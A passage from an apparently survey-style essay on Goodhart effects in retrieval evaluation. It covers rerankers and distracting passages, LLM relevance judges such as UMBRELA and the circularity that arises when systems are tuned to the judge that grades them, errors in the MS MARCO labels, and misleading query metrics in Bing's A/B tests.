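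The evidence is also thin. Ten runs show how much the output varies on these 107 questions, but other questions might give a different result, and all of these came from 13 papers in one field. LeVine and Varjavand deliberately used GPT-4 to grade both quantities so that a difference between graders couldn't explain their findings. This was a reasonable choice, because a grader that simply favoured one method would have raised both of that method's scores. But GPT-4 may judge relevance in the same way as GPT-4o, which would inflate the measured precision of any reranker built on GPT-4o. The same problem arises whenever one model, or a close relative, both ranks and judges. Answer similarity could also penalise an answer for including correct details that the reference lacks.

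The questions and papers came from ARAGOG, a comparison of RAG methods that Eibich, Nagpal and Fred-Ojala published in 2024. LeVine and Varjavand cite it as earlier evidence of the same trade-off, because the systems with the most relevant passages often gave the worst answers. Sentence-window retrieval, which matches the question against single sentences and then supplies the text around them, is one example. It lowered answer similarity in both studies. The studies disagree on reranking, however. LeVine and Varjavand mention in an appendix that the ARAGOG systems with language-model rerankers had the highest answer similarity. The two studies, which used the same questions, support the idea that more relevant passages can accompany worse answers, but leave it unclear whether reranking was the cause.

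### Passages that mislead the generator

An irrelevant passage may do no harm if the generator ignores it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure the harm. They gave a language model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and told it to answer from the passage or, if the passage didn't contain the answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is

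DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A passage has a distracting effect of 0.05 if the model declines to answer with probability 0.95, and an effect close to 1 if the model almost always answers. A model might also answer because it already knows the fact and ignores the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect every passage for a given question about equally, so they mainly use the measure to compare passages for the same question.

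They took 4,700 questions from four datasets, retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and removed every passage that contained or implied the answer. The remaining passages were most distracting at the top of the ranking and steadily less so further down. Reranking the top 20 passages with a cross-encoder raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five.

The likely reason is that rerankers and generators make similar mistakes. To reach the top of the list, an irrelevant passage has to resemble an answer closely enough to get a high score from a model that processes it together with the question. Generators tend to use such passages too. A better reranker may leave fewer irrelevant passages near the top, but those that remain are more likely to mislead the generator.

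One of their example questions is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, which a language model wrote for the experiment, says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

To measure the loss more generally, Amiraz and colleagues put a distractor beside the right passage for questions from Natural Questions. They called a distractor weak if its effect was below 0.2 and hard if above 0.8. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the right passage alone, then the percentage points lost when a distractor was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

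| Generator | Correct with right passage alone (%) | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, even though the prompt also contained the right passage. Larger models lost less within each family, but the 70-billion-parameter model still lost nearly six points. The distractors were chosen to be misleading, so a typical irrelevant passage would do less damage. All seven models date from 2024, and newer, much larger generators are probably harder to mislead. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, such generators kept improving with up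 to 200 passages.

Putting the right passages first doesn't always produce a correct answer. Shim and colleagues give examples from a reasoning task in which the prompt began with each passage that had led to a correct answer when supplied alone. Adding more passages after these could still make the answer wrong, and in some cases it was wrong even without the additions. Scores given to passages one at a time can't predict these errors, because the errors come from combining the passages.

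Training the generator can instead remove some of the harm. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts full of hard distractors and another on ordinary retrieved passages. On Natural Questions prompts with no relevant passage, where the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, the distractor-trained copy was 32.0% accurate and the other 21.0%. When the prompt did include a relevant passage, the distractor-trained copy did slightly worse, at 59.8% compared with 62.4%.

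### Reranking on balance

Rerankers also bring right passages into the prompt that would otherwise be left out, so none of this shows that adding one makes answers worse overall. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, measured the net effect of eight rerankers, each reordering 30 candidates, on nine benchmarks. Five had short answers, graded by exact match. The other four were for deep research agents, which search many times before writing a long answer, and a language model graded the results.

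All eight rerankers improved average results compared with no reranking. On the short-answer benchmarks, exact match rose from 34.3% to between 35.3% and 40.0%, and on the deep research benchmarks the average score rose from 54.0 to between 56.1 and 60.1. The trade-off that LeVine and Varjavand saw is therefore not the usual outcome, though it may still occur on particular collections. BGE-Reranker-Large, which was trained for relevance, raised exact match on HotpotQA from 29.8% to 35.3% but lowered it on Natural Questions from 31.0% to 28.0%. Three others also lowered it on Natural Questions, each by less than a point.

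The best of the eight was Liu and colleagues' own RubricRanker, which selects a set of documents instead of scoring each one separately. They trained it with written criteria for each query, covering whether the set addresses every part of the question, avoids repetition and contradiction, and comes from authoritative and up-to-date sources. It averaged 52.5 on three of the benchmarks, and 51.1 without its final round of reinforcement learning. The same underlying model averaged 48.1 when they trained it to rank by relevance. This result supports ranking on several criteria better than LeVine and Varjavand's own experiment does, because it covers more questions and one of the three benchmarks needed no language model for grading.

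A gain on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues tested Rank4Gen, a reranker trained to choose documents that lead to good answers. It beat BGE-Reranker-Large by 1.8 points on the short-answer benchmarks but by only 0.4 on deep research, a lead too small to be meaningful with 100 to 200 questions sampled per benchmark. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) tested five rerankers on questions whose supporting passages imply the answer without stating it. The rerankers improved results only marginally, and fine-tuning the best of them on this type of question made it worse. A model that has learned to spot passages containing an answer probably has few cues to use when the passages only imply it.

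The evidence that rerankers perform worse on a new subject is weaker than it looks. In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied a reranker trained on web searches to abstracts of COVID-19 papers. Precision@5 fell from 0.60 to 0.40 in a collection of 1,000 papers and to 0.37 in one of 5,000. But they used only 15 queries, and for each one they counted only the top three results before reranking as relevant. The original order therefore automatically scored 0.60, the highest score possible with three relevant documents. Any reranker that pushed one of those three out of the top five would have lost points, even if the document that replaced it was better. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are circular, yet still attribute the drop to the change of subject. Testing that explanation would require independent relevance judgements.

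### Scoring more candidates

A builder also has to decide how many candidates the reranker should score. Scoring more would seem to be better, at least until it takes too much compute, because the reranker is supposed to be more accurate than the retriever. A relevant passage at rank 300 can't reach the generator if the reranker scores only the first 100.

Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested this on five academic and three company datasets by raising the number of candidates from 10 to 5,000 or so and measuring recall@10. In the 2025 revision of the study, Jacob and colleagues counted each combination of dataset, retriever and cross-encoder as one experiment and recorded how often each of these outcomes occurred:

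| Outcome | Academic data (60 experiments) | Company data (27 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker beat the retriever for some number of candidates | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It did so, and never fell below the retriever | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It did so, and was at its best with the most candidates | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It did so, but was worse than the retriever with the most candidates | 53.3% | 44.4% |

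Reranking nearly always helped at some point, but in about half of the experiments the benefit later turned into a loss. This failure occurs one step earlier than the one in LeVine and Varjavand's study, before any generator is involved. Recall@10 counts relevant documents, so a loss means the reranker's score had stopped tracking relevance itself.

Jacob and colleagues looked at queries for which recall had dropped and found what they call phantom hits, documents with high scores and no apparent connection to the query. One query was a claim about how a chemical binds to a human protein. OpenAI's embedding model had ranked a relevant paper first and a trial of exercise for frail older people 3,646th. The reranker moved the exercise trial up to third and the relevant paper down to 35th. For a query about children in Gabon, another reranker ranked a document describing a dishwashing sink fourth.

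Jacob and colleagues checked by hand whether recall had dropped because the rerankers were finding good documents that nobody had labelled, and ruled this out for the cases they examined. They suspect that the rerankers saw too few irrelevant passages in training. An embedding model can learn from thousands of them at once, while cross-encoders take more compute to train and see far fewer. One team they cite used 16,384 random negatives for its embedding model and four for its reranker. The reranker's other negatives probably come from the top of a retriever's list, so it gets little practice with documents from further down. If that is right, this is extremal Goodhart, since the score tracks relevance among the kinds of documents it was built for but not outside them. Jacob and colleagues didn't retrain a reranker to test this conjecture.

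The number of candidates can also change which reranker looks better. In the 2024 version, Voyage AI's full-size reranker sometimes beat its lighter one with 50 candidates and lost to it with 500. A company that tests rerankers with one number of candidates and deploys with another could choose the worse one.

The main exception was BM25 on company data, where reranking more candidates kept improving the results. BM25 left so much room for improvement that reranking was bound to look good. OpenAI's embedding model on its own found about 1.5 times as many relevant documents as BM25.

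Later tests also found a limit, but it was gentler and came with far fewer candidates. Liu and colleagues gave RubricRanker between 10 and 50 candidates and measured the quality of the final answers. The gains levelled off or reversed after 30 candidates on one benchmark and 40 on another. RubricRanker takes in all its candidates at once, so they suggest that the input became too long. MongoDB reports that the nDCG@10 of rerank-2.5, a reranker it sells, rose from 83.0% with ten candidates to 84.4% with 50, then dropped slightly with 200, a decline it has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

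### The arithmetic of choosing the best

Choosing from more documents can lead to a worse choice. A simple model shows when this can happen. Suppose each document has a usefulness U, and the reranker's score is U plus an independent error. U and the error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the document with the highest score.

Usefulness and error each have a variance of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2. If m is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws, the expected top score is √2 × m. Because the variances are equal, half of that is usefulness, or m/√2. For 10, 100 and 1,000 documents, m is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, which gives an expected usefulness of 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29. Each tenfold increase in documents brings a smaller gain, but expected usefulness never falls. Larger normal errors would shrink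 the gains but not reverse them.

Now suppose that one document in 1,000 is a phantom hit, which has a usefulness of 0 but always gets the highest score. The probability that a pool of n documents contains no phantom hit is 0.999^n, and in that case the system does as well as before. Otherwise it picks a useless document. Multiplying the earlier figures by 0.999^n gives the last column of the table.

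| Documents scored | Expected usefulness, normal errors only | Chance of no phantom hit | Expected usefulness with phantom hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 90.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 36.8% | 0.84 |

Expected usefulness now peaks at roughly 130 documents, then falls, and is lower with 1,000 documents than with ten. A team that tested this reranker on ten candidates would see a phantom hit in only one query out of 100 and might well dismiss it as a fluke.

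In this model, a reversal requires rare, large errors. This agrees with *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), where stronger selection made the outcome worse only if very large errors were much more common than a normal distribution allows. Jacob and colleagues compare reranking to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. When N is large, the chosen answer often wins because of a flaw in the scoring. The comparison is only an analogy, because they don't report how often phantom hits occur or how reranker errors are distributed.

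The model also assumes that the thousandth document is as likely to be useful as the tenth. In practice, the retriever has already put most of the good documents near the top, and almost everything further down is useless. Ordinary errors alone can then make results worse as more documents are reranked, because each useless document adds another chance of an error large enough to put it above a good one. For example, if one document has a usefulness of 3 and all the others have 0, a reranker with standard normal errors picks the good one about 90% of the time from 10 documents, 68% from 100 and 41% from 1,000. Both effects may have contributed to the falling recall, although a dishwashing sink in fourth place looks more like a large error than ordinary noise. Stopping at 50 or 100 candidates limits both effects because it excludes documents that the retriever rated poorly.

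A reranker that compares documents with each other may avoid the decline. Jacob and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 20 documents at a time and asked it to rank them, starting at the bottom of the retriever's list and moving up ten places at a time. Recall@10 was well above that of the cross-encoders and kept rising as the number of candidates went from 50 to 1,000. They tested this with only one retriever, and they consider it too slow for practical use. GPT-4o mini also had no special training for ranking, so it is unclear whether comparing documents or using a more capable model made the difference.

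## Language models as relevance judges

Human assessors judge relevance much as a reranker does, and for decades retrieval systems were evaluated against their labels. Since about 2023, language models have taken over much of the judging. They make testing far cheaper, but they also let a builder put the judge, or a close copy of it, inside the system it will grade. This is circularity, in which the same model or method both shapes a system's output and scores it.

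### From paid assessors to UMBRELA

Human judgements take a long time to collect. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that judging a single TREC track, which typically covers a few tens of queries, takes six contractors two to four weeks. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes two cheaper alternatives to trained assessors: crowd workers, who make more mistakes, and records of users' clicks, which cost almost nothing but are noisy and biased.

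Pooling also leaves some good passages unlabeled. Nobody can call the assessors back for every new system, but a language model can label those passages at any time.

Assessors can misread a query because they often aren't the person who typed it. *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, a 2024 paper from Microsoft, proposes collecting careful feedback from real searchers and choosing a model and prompt whose labels match it. Microsoft now uses OpenAI's models to judge Bing's search results, according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025).

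Microsoft released no software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt the judge as a free tool. UMBRELA sends GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks for a grade:

- 0 if the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query
- 2 if it has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material
- 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

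The prompt instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, rate how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then give a single overall score. It includes no worked examples.

Upadhyay and colleagues tried UMBRELA on passages that people had graded on the same scale for TREC's Deep Learning track between 2019 and 2023. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

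kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of labels that match and c is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Depending on the year, it came to between 0.31 and 0.37, or between 0.42 and 0.50 when they merged the four grades into "relevant" and "not relevant". UMBRELA agreed with about 75% of the human 0s but only about 30% of the 2s.

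Yet the two sets of labels put the competing systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94. Both results can hold because a system's score is an average over many passages and queries. If the judge overrates some passages and underrates others at random, most of the errors cancel out, and if it overrates every system equally, the order doesn't change. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of chatbots in which the machine's labels produced exactly the same ranking of systems as people's labels, although agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12 for some measures.

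A language model's errors in judging relevance cancel only if they are unrelated to which system returned the passage. Much of the argument about replacing human judges depends on whether this is true.

The reliability of a language model's labels also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that a language model labelled passages too generously. The model's labels were good enough to rank systems by nDCG@10 or reciprocal rank, but not by precision@10 or recall@10.

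### The case for replacing people

The 2024 RAG track at TREC gave UMBRELA a larger trial. Each system had to return 100 passages for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA graded the results, and human assessors separately graded results for a sample of the queries. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared how the two sets of grades ranked about 75 runs and found a Kendall's tau of 0.89. The queries were new, so the human grades couldn't have been in GPT-4o's training data.

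The organisers also tried combining human assessors with UMBRELA. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page lists conditions in which assessors skipped every passage that UMBRELA had graded 0, and others in which they also saw its grade before giving their own. Neither approach brought the rankings closer to the fully manual ones. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness", and that involving people brought no obvious benefit for its cost.

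Agreement was weaker on individual queries, where tau was 0.55, and the assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Neither fact greatly weakens the case for using UMBRELA, because a research team usually wants to know which system is better on average. For that purpose, UMBRELA seems clearly preferable, since it ranks systems in nearly the same order as the assessors at a small fraction of the price.

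### Agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that an earlier team had found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 but still warned against giving up human judges, because a language model may have unknown biases. A slightly higher tau on new data doesn't rule out such biases.

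They also object that weak runs raise tau, because any judge can tell a very poor run from a good one. Without the bottom 15 runs, tau fell to 0.84, and among the top 20 it was only 0.51. The two rankings therefore disagreed on about 24% of pairs among those 20, the runs a researcher would most want to beat. UMBRELA ranked the assessors' top run sixth, and its own top run came fifth in the assessors' ranking.

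Some of this drop would occur with any judge, since good systems have similar scores and small errors can swap them. People had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and no second group of assessors judged the same passages. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites Ellen Voorhees's finding that assessors often disagree about individual documents but still produce fairly stable rankings of systems. Without a second group, we cannot tell whether two groups of people would have done much better than 0.51 among these top 20.

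Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo designed a run called uwc1 to score well with an automatic judge. The team collected candidates from 15 ordinary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and sorted them by the results. The run ranked 5th on UMBRELA's grades but 28th on the human assessors' grades. The team used an older published prompt instead of UMBRELA's, so keeping the wording of UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have prevented this.

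UMBRELA overrated this run, though 28th out of 75 is still respectable. The same team's other entry, uwc2, reranked the organisers' baseline using a language model's grades. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th by human labels. Reranking with a language model therefore inflated one run's position and brought a real improvement in the other. Two runs are too few to show which outcome is more common.

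### Reranking every system with the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone used UMBRELA. They sorted each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades, keeping ties in their original order. They scored the new lists once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the human labels. The table shows tau between the machine and human rankings, with a dash where they gave no figure.

| Systems compared | Original runs | Runs reranked with UMBRELA |
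|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in dispute rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve systems now had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost no room for improvement. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a search finds three passages, A, B and C. The judge grades them 3, 2 and 1, while people grade them 1, 3 and 0. One system sorts by the judge's grades and returns A, B, C. Another returns B, A, C. Their nDCG scores are:

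| Order returned | By the judge's grades | By human grades |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| B, A, C | 0.84 | 1.00 |

A team that trusted the judge would choose the worse system.

Once every system follows the judge's own order, the machine score depends only on which passages a system retrieved, not on how well it orders them. The judge's errors also stop cancelling out, because the passages it overrates are now at the top of every system's ranking.

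The negative tau among the top five systems is weak evidence that the judge favours worse systems, because it rests on only ten pairs. UMBRELA and the assessors agreed on three pairs and disagreed on seven, and two random orders of five systems would disagree on seven or more about 24% of the time. People may not be able to separate the twelve leading systems reliably either, since the systems' human scores lie within 0.04 of each other and come from 27 queries. The drop from 0.84 to 0.63 among 60 systems is much better evidence, because it rests on 1,770 pairs.

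Reranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved the systems by human standards. A builder who added it would probably have given users better results, so this isn't over-optimisation in the sense of making results worse. But the score rose much more than quality did, and became less useful for telling which system was better. Clarke and Dietz cite Goodhart's law and predict that such judges will agree even less with people as builders use them in subtler ways, such as labelling training data.

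Their simulation is an extreme case, because the systems used the same labels that later graded them. A milder form of the problem can occur without copying. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers" among language-model judges. It found no such bias towards machine-written text, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade passages higher after a language model rewrote them. That test used only one combination of writer and judge, but it suggests that the bias comes more from a shared way of estimating relevance than from a shared writing style.

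### Rerankers as judges

If judging and reranking are the same task, an ordinary reranker should make a passable judge. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, using eight rerankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families that ranged from 220 million to 32 billion parameters. Some answer "true" or "false", which can serve directly as a label. For the others, Meng and colleagues treated every passage above a cut-off score as relevant. On the Deep Learning track data, the rerankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons, both at agreeing with human labels and at ranking retrieval systems.

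Meng and colleagues then used the rerankers to judge nine systems: BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each of the eight rerankers. Each judge tended to give the highest scores to its own reranker and others of the same family. RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B each ranked itself first and the other second. This is almost unavoidable, because a reranker puts the passages it scores highest at the top and then labels those same passages as relevant.

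The judges were also biased between families, which is more surprising. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's families second best and the Rank1 family much lower, sometimes close to BM25 alone. Rank1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the other two families do not. When scored with human labels on the 2019 data, the Rank1 systems were only slightly worse than the other two families. Their mean average precision (a score that rewards putting all the relevant passages early) was 0.40 to 0.42, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the other two families and 0.25 for BM25. Even these figures probably underrate Rank1, because between 15% and 19% of the passages in its top ten had no human label and counted as irrelevant. A company that used monoT5 to choose a reranker could have rejected Rank1 because it seemed to add little to BM25.

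### A report writer with inside knowledge

The same problem can affect the grading of written answers. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how much a RAG system could gain from knowing how a judge would grade its reports. They used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC track. For each request, assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets without help from a language model. A nugget is one fact that a good answer should contain, written here as a question with its correct answers.

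The judge was a grading program that used the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It checked each sentence of a report for nuggets and for whether the cited document supported the sentence. The main scores were nugget recall, the share of the nuggets that appeared in the report, and citation support, the share of citations that backed up their sentences. Dietz and colleagues built their own report writer, Crucible, and tested three ways that knowing about the evaluation could raise its scores.

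A builder who knows only what an evaluation measures can concentrate on those qualities and neglect others. Crucible, which was designed with this evaluation in mind, scored 16% to 100% higher, depending on the measure, than GINGER, a similar system built for a different evaluation. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the two systems differ in other ways and the experiment did not measure any quality that Crucible might have neglected.

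A builder may also know the judge's prompts. Dietz and colleagues had Crucible run the judge's own checks on its draft sentences and discard those that failed. Checking the citations raised citation support by 18% to 20%. A stricter version that also checked the source passages for nuggets raised it by 24% to 33%. The share of sentences containing a nugget rose by 3% to 7%. Nugget recall usually fell, because the checks can only remove sentences.

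Finally, a system may be able to predict the nuggets. Crucible writes its own list of nuggets before it drafts a report, and some of them match the assessors'. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it predicted the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay one plaintiff. To find the limit of this effect, Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the assessors' full list, which raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. When Crucible had both the nuggets and the prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all the measures.

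Dietz and colleagues do not regard these scores as a real achievement. A report that contains every fact the assessors wanted may well be a good one for that request, but its score doesn't show how well the system will do on the next request, for which nobody will supply the list of facts. This resembles overfitting to one test set. A system that knows the judge's prompts, however, can run the judge's checks on any new request, so its score will stay high.

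It is less clear whether those checks would help readers. Dietz and colleagues compared two reports on the same request, one from the basic system and one from a version that used both the prompts and the nuggets. They couldn't agree on which report had more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the citations in the second more.

Results from TREC in 2025 are more informative. On a track with an automatic judge, checking citations raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the methods that checked citations scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On another track, where people judged the citations, the team's methods scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the human scores varied much more between methods than the near-perfect automatic scores of the methods that checked citations.

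### When people and models disagree

Thomas and colleagues accept that circularity is a risk but object to how critics argue from it. If a language model and a group of assessors rank systems differently, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Finding out requires comparing both with a better standard. They call labels "gold" only if they come from a person who knows the subject and had the question. Most labels come from third parties guessing what that person wanted. A language model is another third party, and Thomas and colleagues think it should be tested the same way as the human ones.

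In earlier work on Microsoft's Bing, Thomas and colleagues report that the model agreed with real searchers' labels more often than the company's third-party human judges did. This is the best kind of evidence for replacing human judges with models, though five of the six people who wrote the paper work at Microsoft, which relies on model judges. Thomas and colleagues also say that models seem poor at judging medical text and that small changes to a prompt can alter the labels.

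The objection is a good response to the low tau among the top 20 original runs. In one of UMBRELA's examples, an assessor had given the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people. UMBRELA gave the passage a 0, which seems right. If assessors make enough errors like that, their errors explain part of the disagreement.

Clarke's team built the uwc1 run to appeal to a language model, and it scored far better with a language model judge than with human assessors. Random mistakes by the assessors are a less convincing explanation here, because they would not be expected to affect this run more than others. uwc1 may really have been one of the best systems, and the assessors may have missed this, but the simpler explanation is that the judge overrated it.

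Clarke and Dietz's simulation lacks a useful control, which would sort the passages by one assessor's grades and score them with another's. Replacing the judge in the three-passage example with a second person would not change the scores. Thomas and colleagues similarly point out that an assessor who ranked the results and then graded them would find that ranking excellent. Some of the difference between 0.95 and 0.70 would therefore appear with any two judges if one of them also did the ranking.

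In practice, though, a search engine can consult a language model before it answers each query, which it can't do with a TREC assessor. Thomas and colleagues reply that the computation required will limit this for now, since a search engine has to respond in a fraction of a second while evaluation can take hours or days. That limit is weakening as judges come to need less computation, which makes them easier to build into the systems they grade. The rerankers that rivalled UMBRELA were designed to run inside search systems. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) has a language model write programs that grade documents without calling the model each time.

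### Better than the official answers

Human labels can also fail as a target, as they did in MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries used to train many retrievers and rerankers. Assessors looked at ten candidate passages for each query and marked one that contained an answer. They were not asked to find the best passage or to mark all the good ones, and 94% of the 6,980 queries in the development set have only one marked passage. The public leaderboard ranked systems by how high they placed a marked passage.

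Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, noticed that the top results of neural rerankers often looked better than the official answers. They ran one reranker on all 6,980 queries. For the 5,112 queries where its first result differed from the official answer, they asked crowd workers which passage better answered the question. The workers preferred the reranker's result 58.6% of the time.

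The workers made mistakes too. For the other 1,868 queries, the system's first result was the official answer, and the workers compared it with the system's second result. They chose the official answer 65.7% of the time. Arabzadeh and colleagues put the workers' error rate at roughly a third, assuming the official answer was better in every case. Random errors push the split towards 50%, so they can't explain why the workers preferred the system's result for most of the 5,112 disputed queries. If the same error rate applied there, the system's result would actually have been better for about three-quarters of those queries.

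Not all of these preferences mean that the official label was wrong. In one pair, both passages described the basic steps of a waltz, but the official one depended on a diagram the reader couldn't see. Many official answers were relevant but not the best available, and the scoring still penalised a system for ranking anything above them.

The consequences were greatest at the top of the leaderboard. Arabzadeh and colleagues collected the top results of 12 systems for 500 queries, had workers compare them in pairs, and used the winners as a new answer key. The old and new rankings of 16 systems had a tau of 0.65. The system ranked first by the official answers fell to seventh, and the one ranked third rose to first. In direct comparisons, workers significantly preferred the top results of three systems to the official answers. Tuning any of those three to score perfectly on the official answers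 would therefore have made its top results worse.

This supports Thomas and colleagues on one point, that a system may be right when it disagrees with human labels. But people supplied the evidence, so it doesn't show that they are dispensable. They did better when they compared two passages directly than when they picked an acceptable one from a list. MS MARCO's labels are also much sparser than TREC's, so they are weak evidence of how often the TREC assessors were wrong in 2024.

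Dietz and colleagues warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that having people check a model's labels can turn into rubber-stamping. People who see a model's answer first tend to accept it even when it is wrong, and more so as they tire. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that experts instead decide which facts, or nuggets, an answer needs before they see any suggestion from a model, and that the model only check whether each answer contains them. This prevents rubber-stamping, but the nuggets can still leak to the system being evaluated. In the Crucible experiment, people had written every nugget, and the system still got a near-perfect score once it had the list.

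## Web search measured by what users do

A commercial search engine can evaluate its results without judges, because it also records its users' queries, clicks and visits. These records are hard to interpret. Someone who types a second query may have become interested in the subject, or may have failed to find the answer the first time.

### A bug that raised queries and revenue

Search companies test most changes with controlled experiments, or A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the old version or the new one and compare what the two groups do. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Microsoft's executives had made Bing's share of all web queries and its revenue per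 search two of their top goals, so by these figures the broken version looked like a large improvement.

People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less relevant compared with the ads. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

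To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment can reveal little about the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. Sessions per user should rise when search improves, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should fall, since people need fewer attempts to finish a task. But a fall is an improvement only if people finish their tasks, because someone who gives up after one query also lowers queries per session.

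With some invented numbers, the total can point the wrong way at first:

| Situation | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Bug, first month | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Bug, a year later | 900 | 9 | 2.2 | 17,820 |
| Better search, first month | 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 18,360 |
| Better search, a year later | 1,100 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 22,770 |

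A team that looked only at total queries in the first month would keep the bug and reject the improvement. Over a year, the total ranks the two correctly, so an executive could reasonably want more queries, but an engineer should not use total queries to judge an experiment.

This is a case of causal Goodhart. Good search engines attract more queries in the long run, but a change that produces more queries doesn't necessarily make search better. There is also some direct evidence that repeated searching is a bad sign. *What Matters in a Measure* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that recorded searchers' faces and found that queries they later reworded were associated with expressions of anger.

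### Counting visits instead

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later book, that Bing also considers revenue but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, because judging experiments by revenue alone could lead a company to cover its site with ads.

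People seem to change their habits after using a better or worse version of a search engine. For about three weeks after one 47-day experiment at Bing ended, the two groups still differed in sessions per user, although both now had the same search engine. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and three months later the affected groups had not fully returned to their earlier levels.

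The drawback of sessions per user is that it is slow and hard to shift. An experiment estimates the percentage change in a metric, and the width of the 95% confidence interval around that estimate is roughly proportional to

CV / √n,

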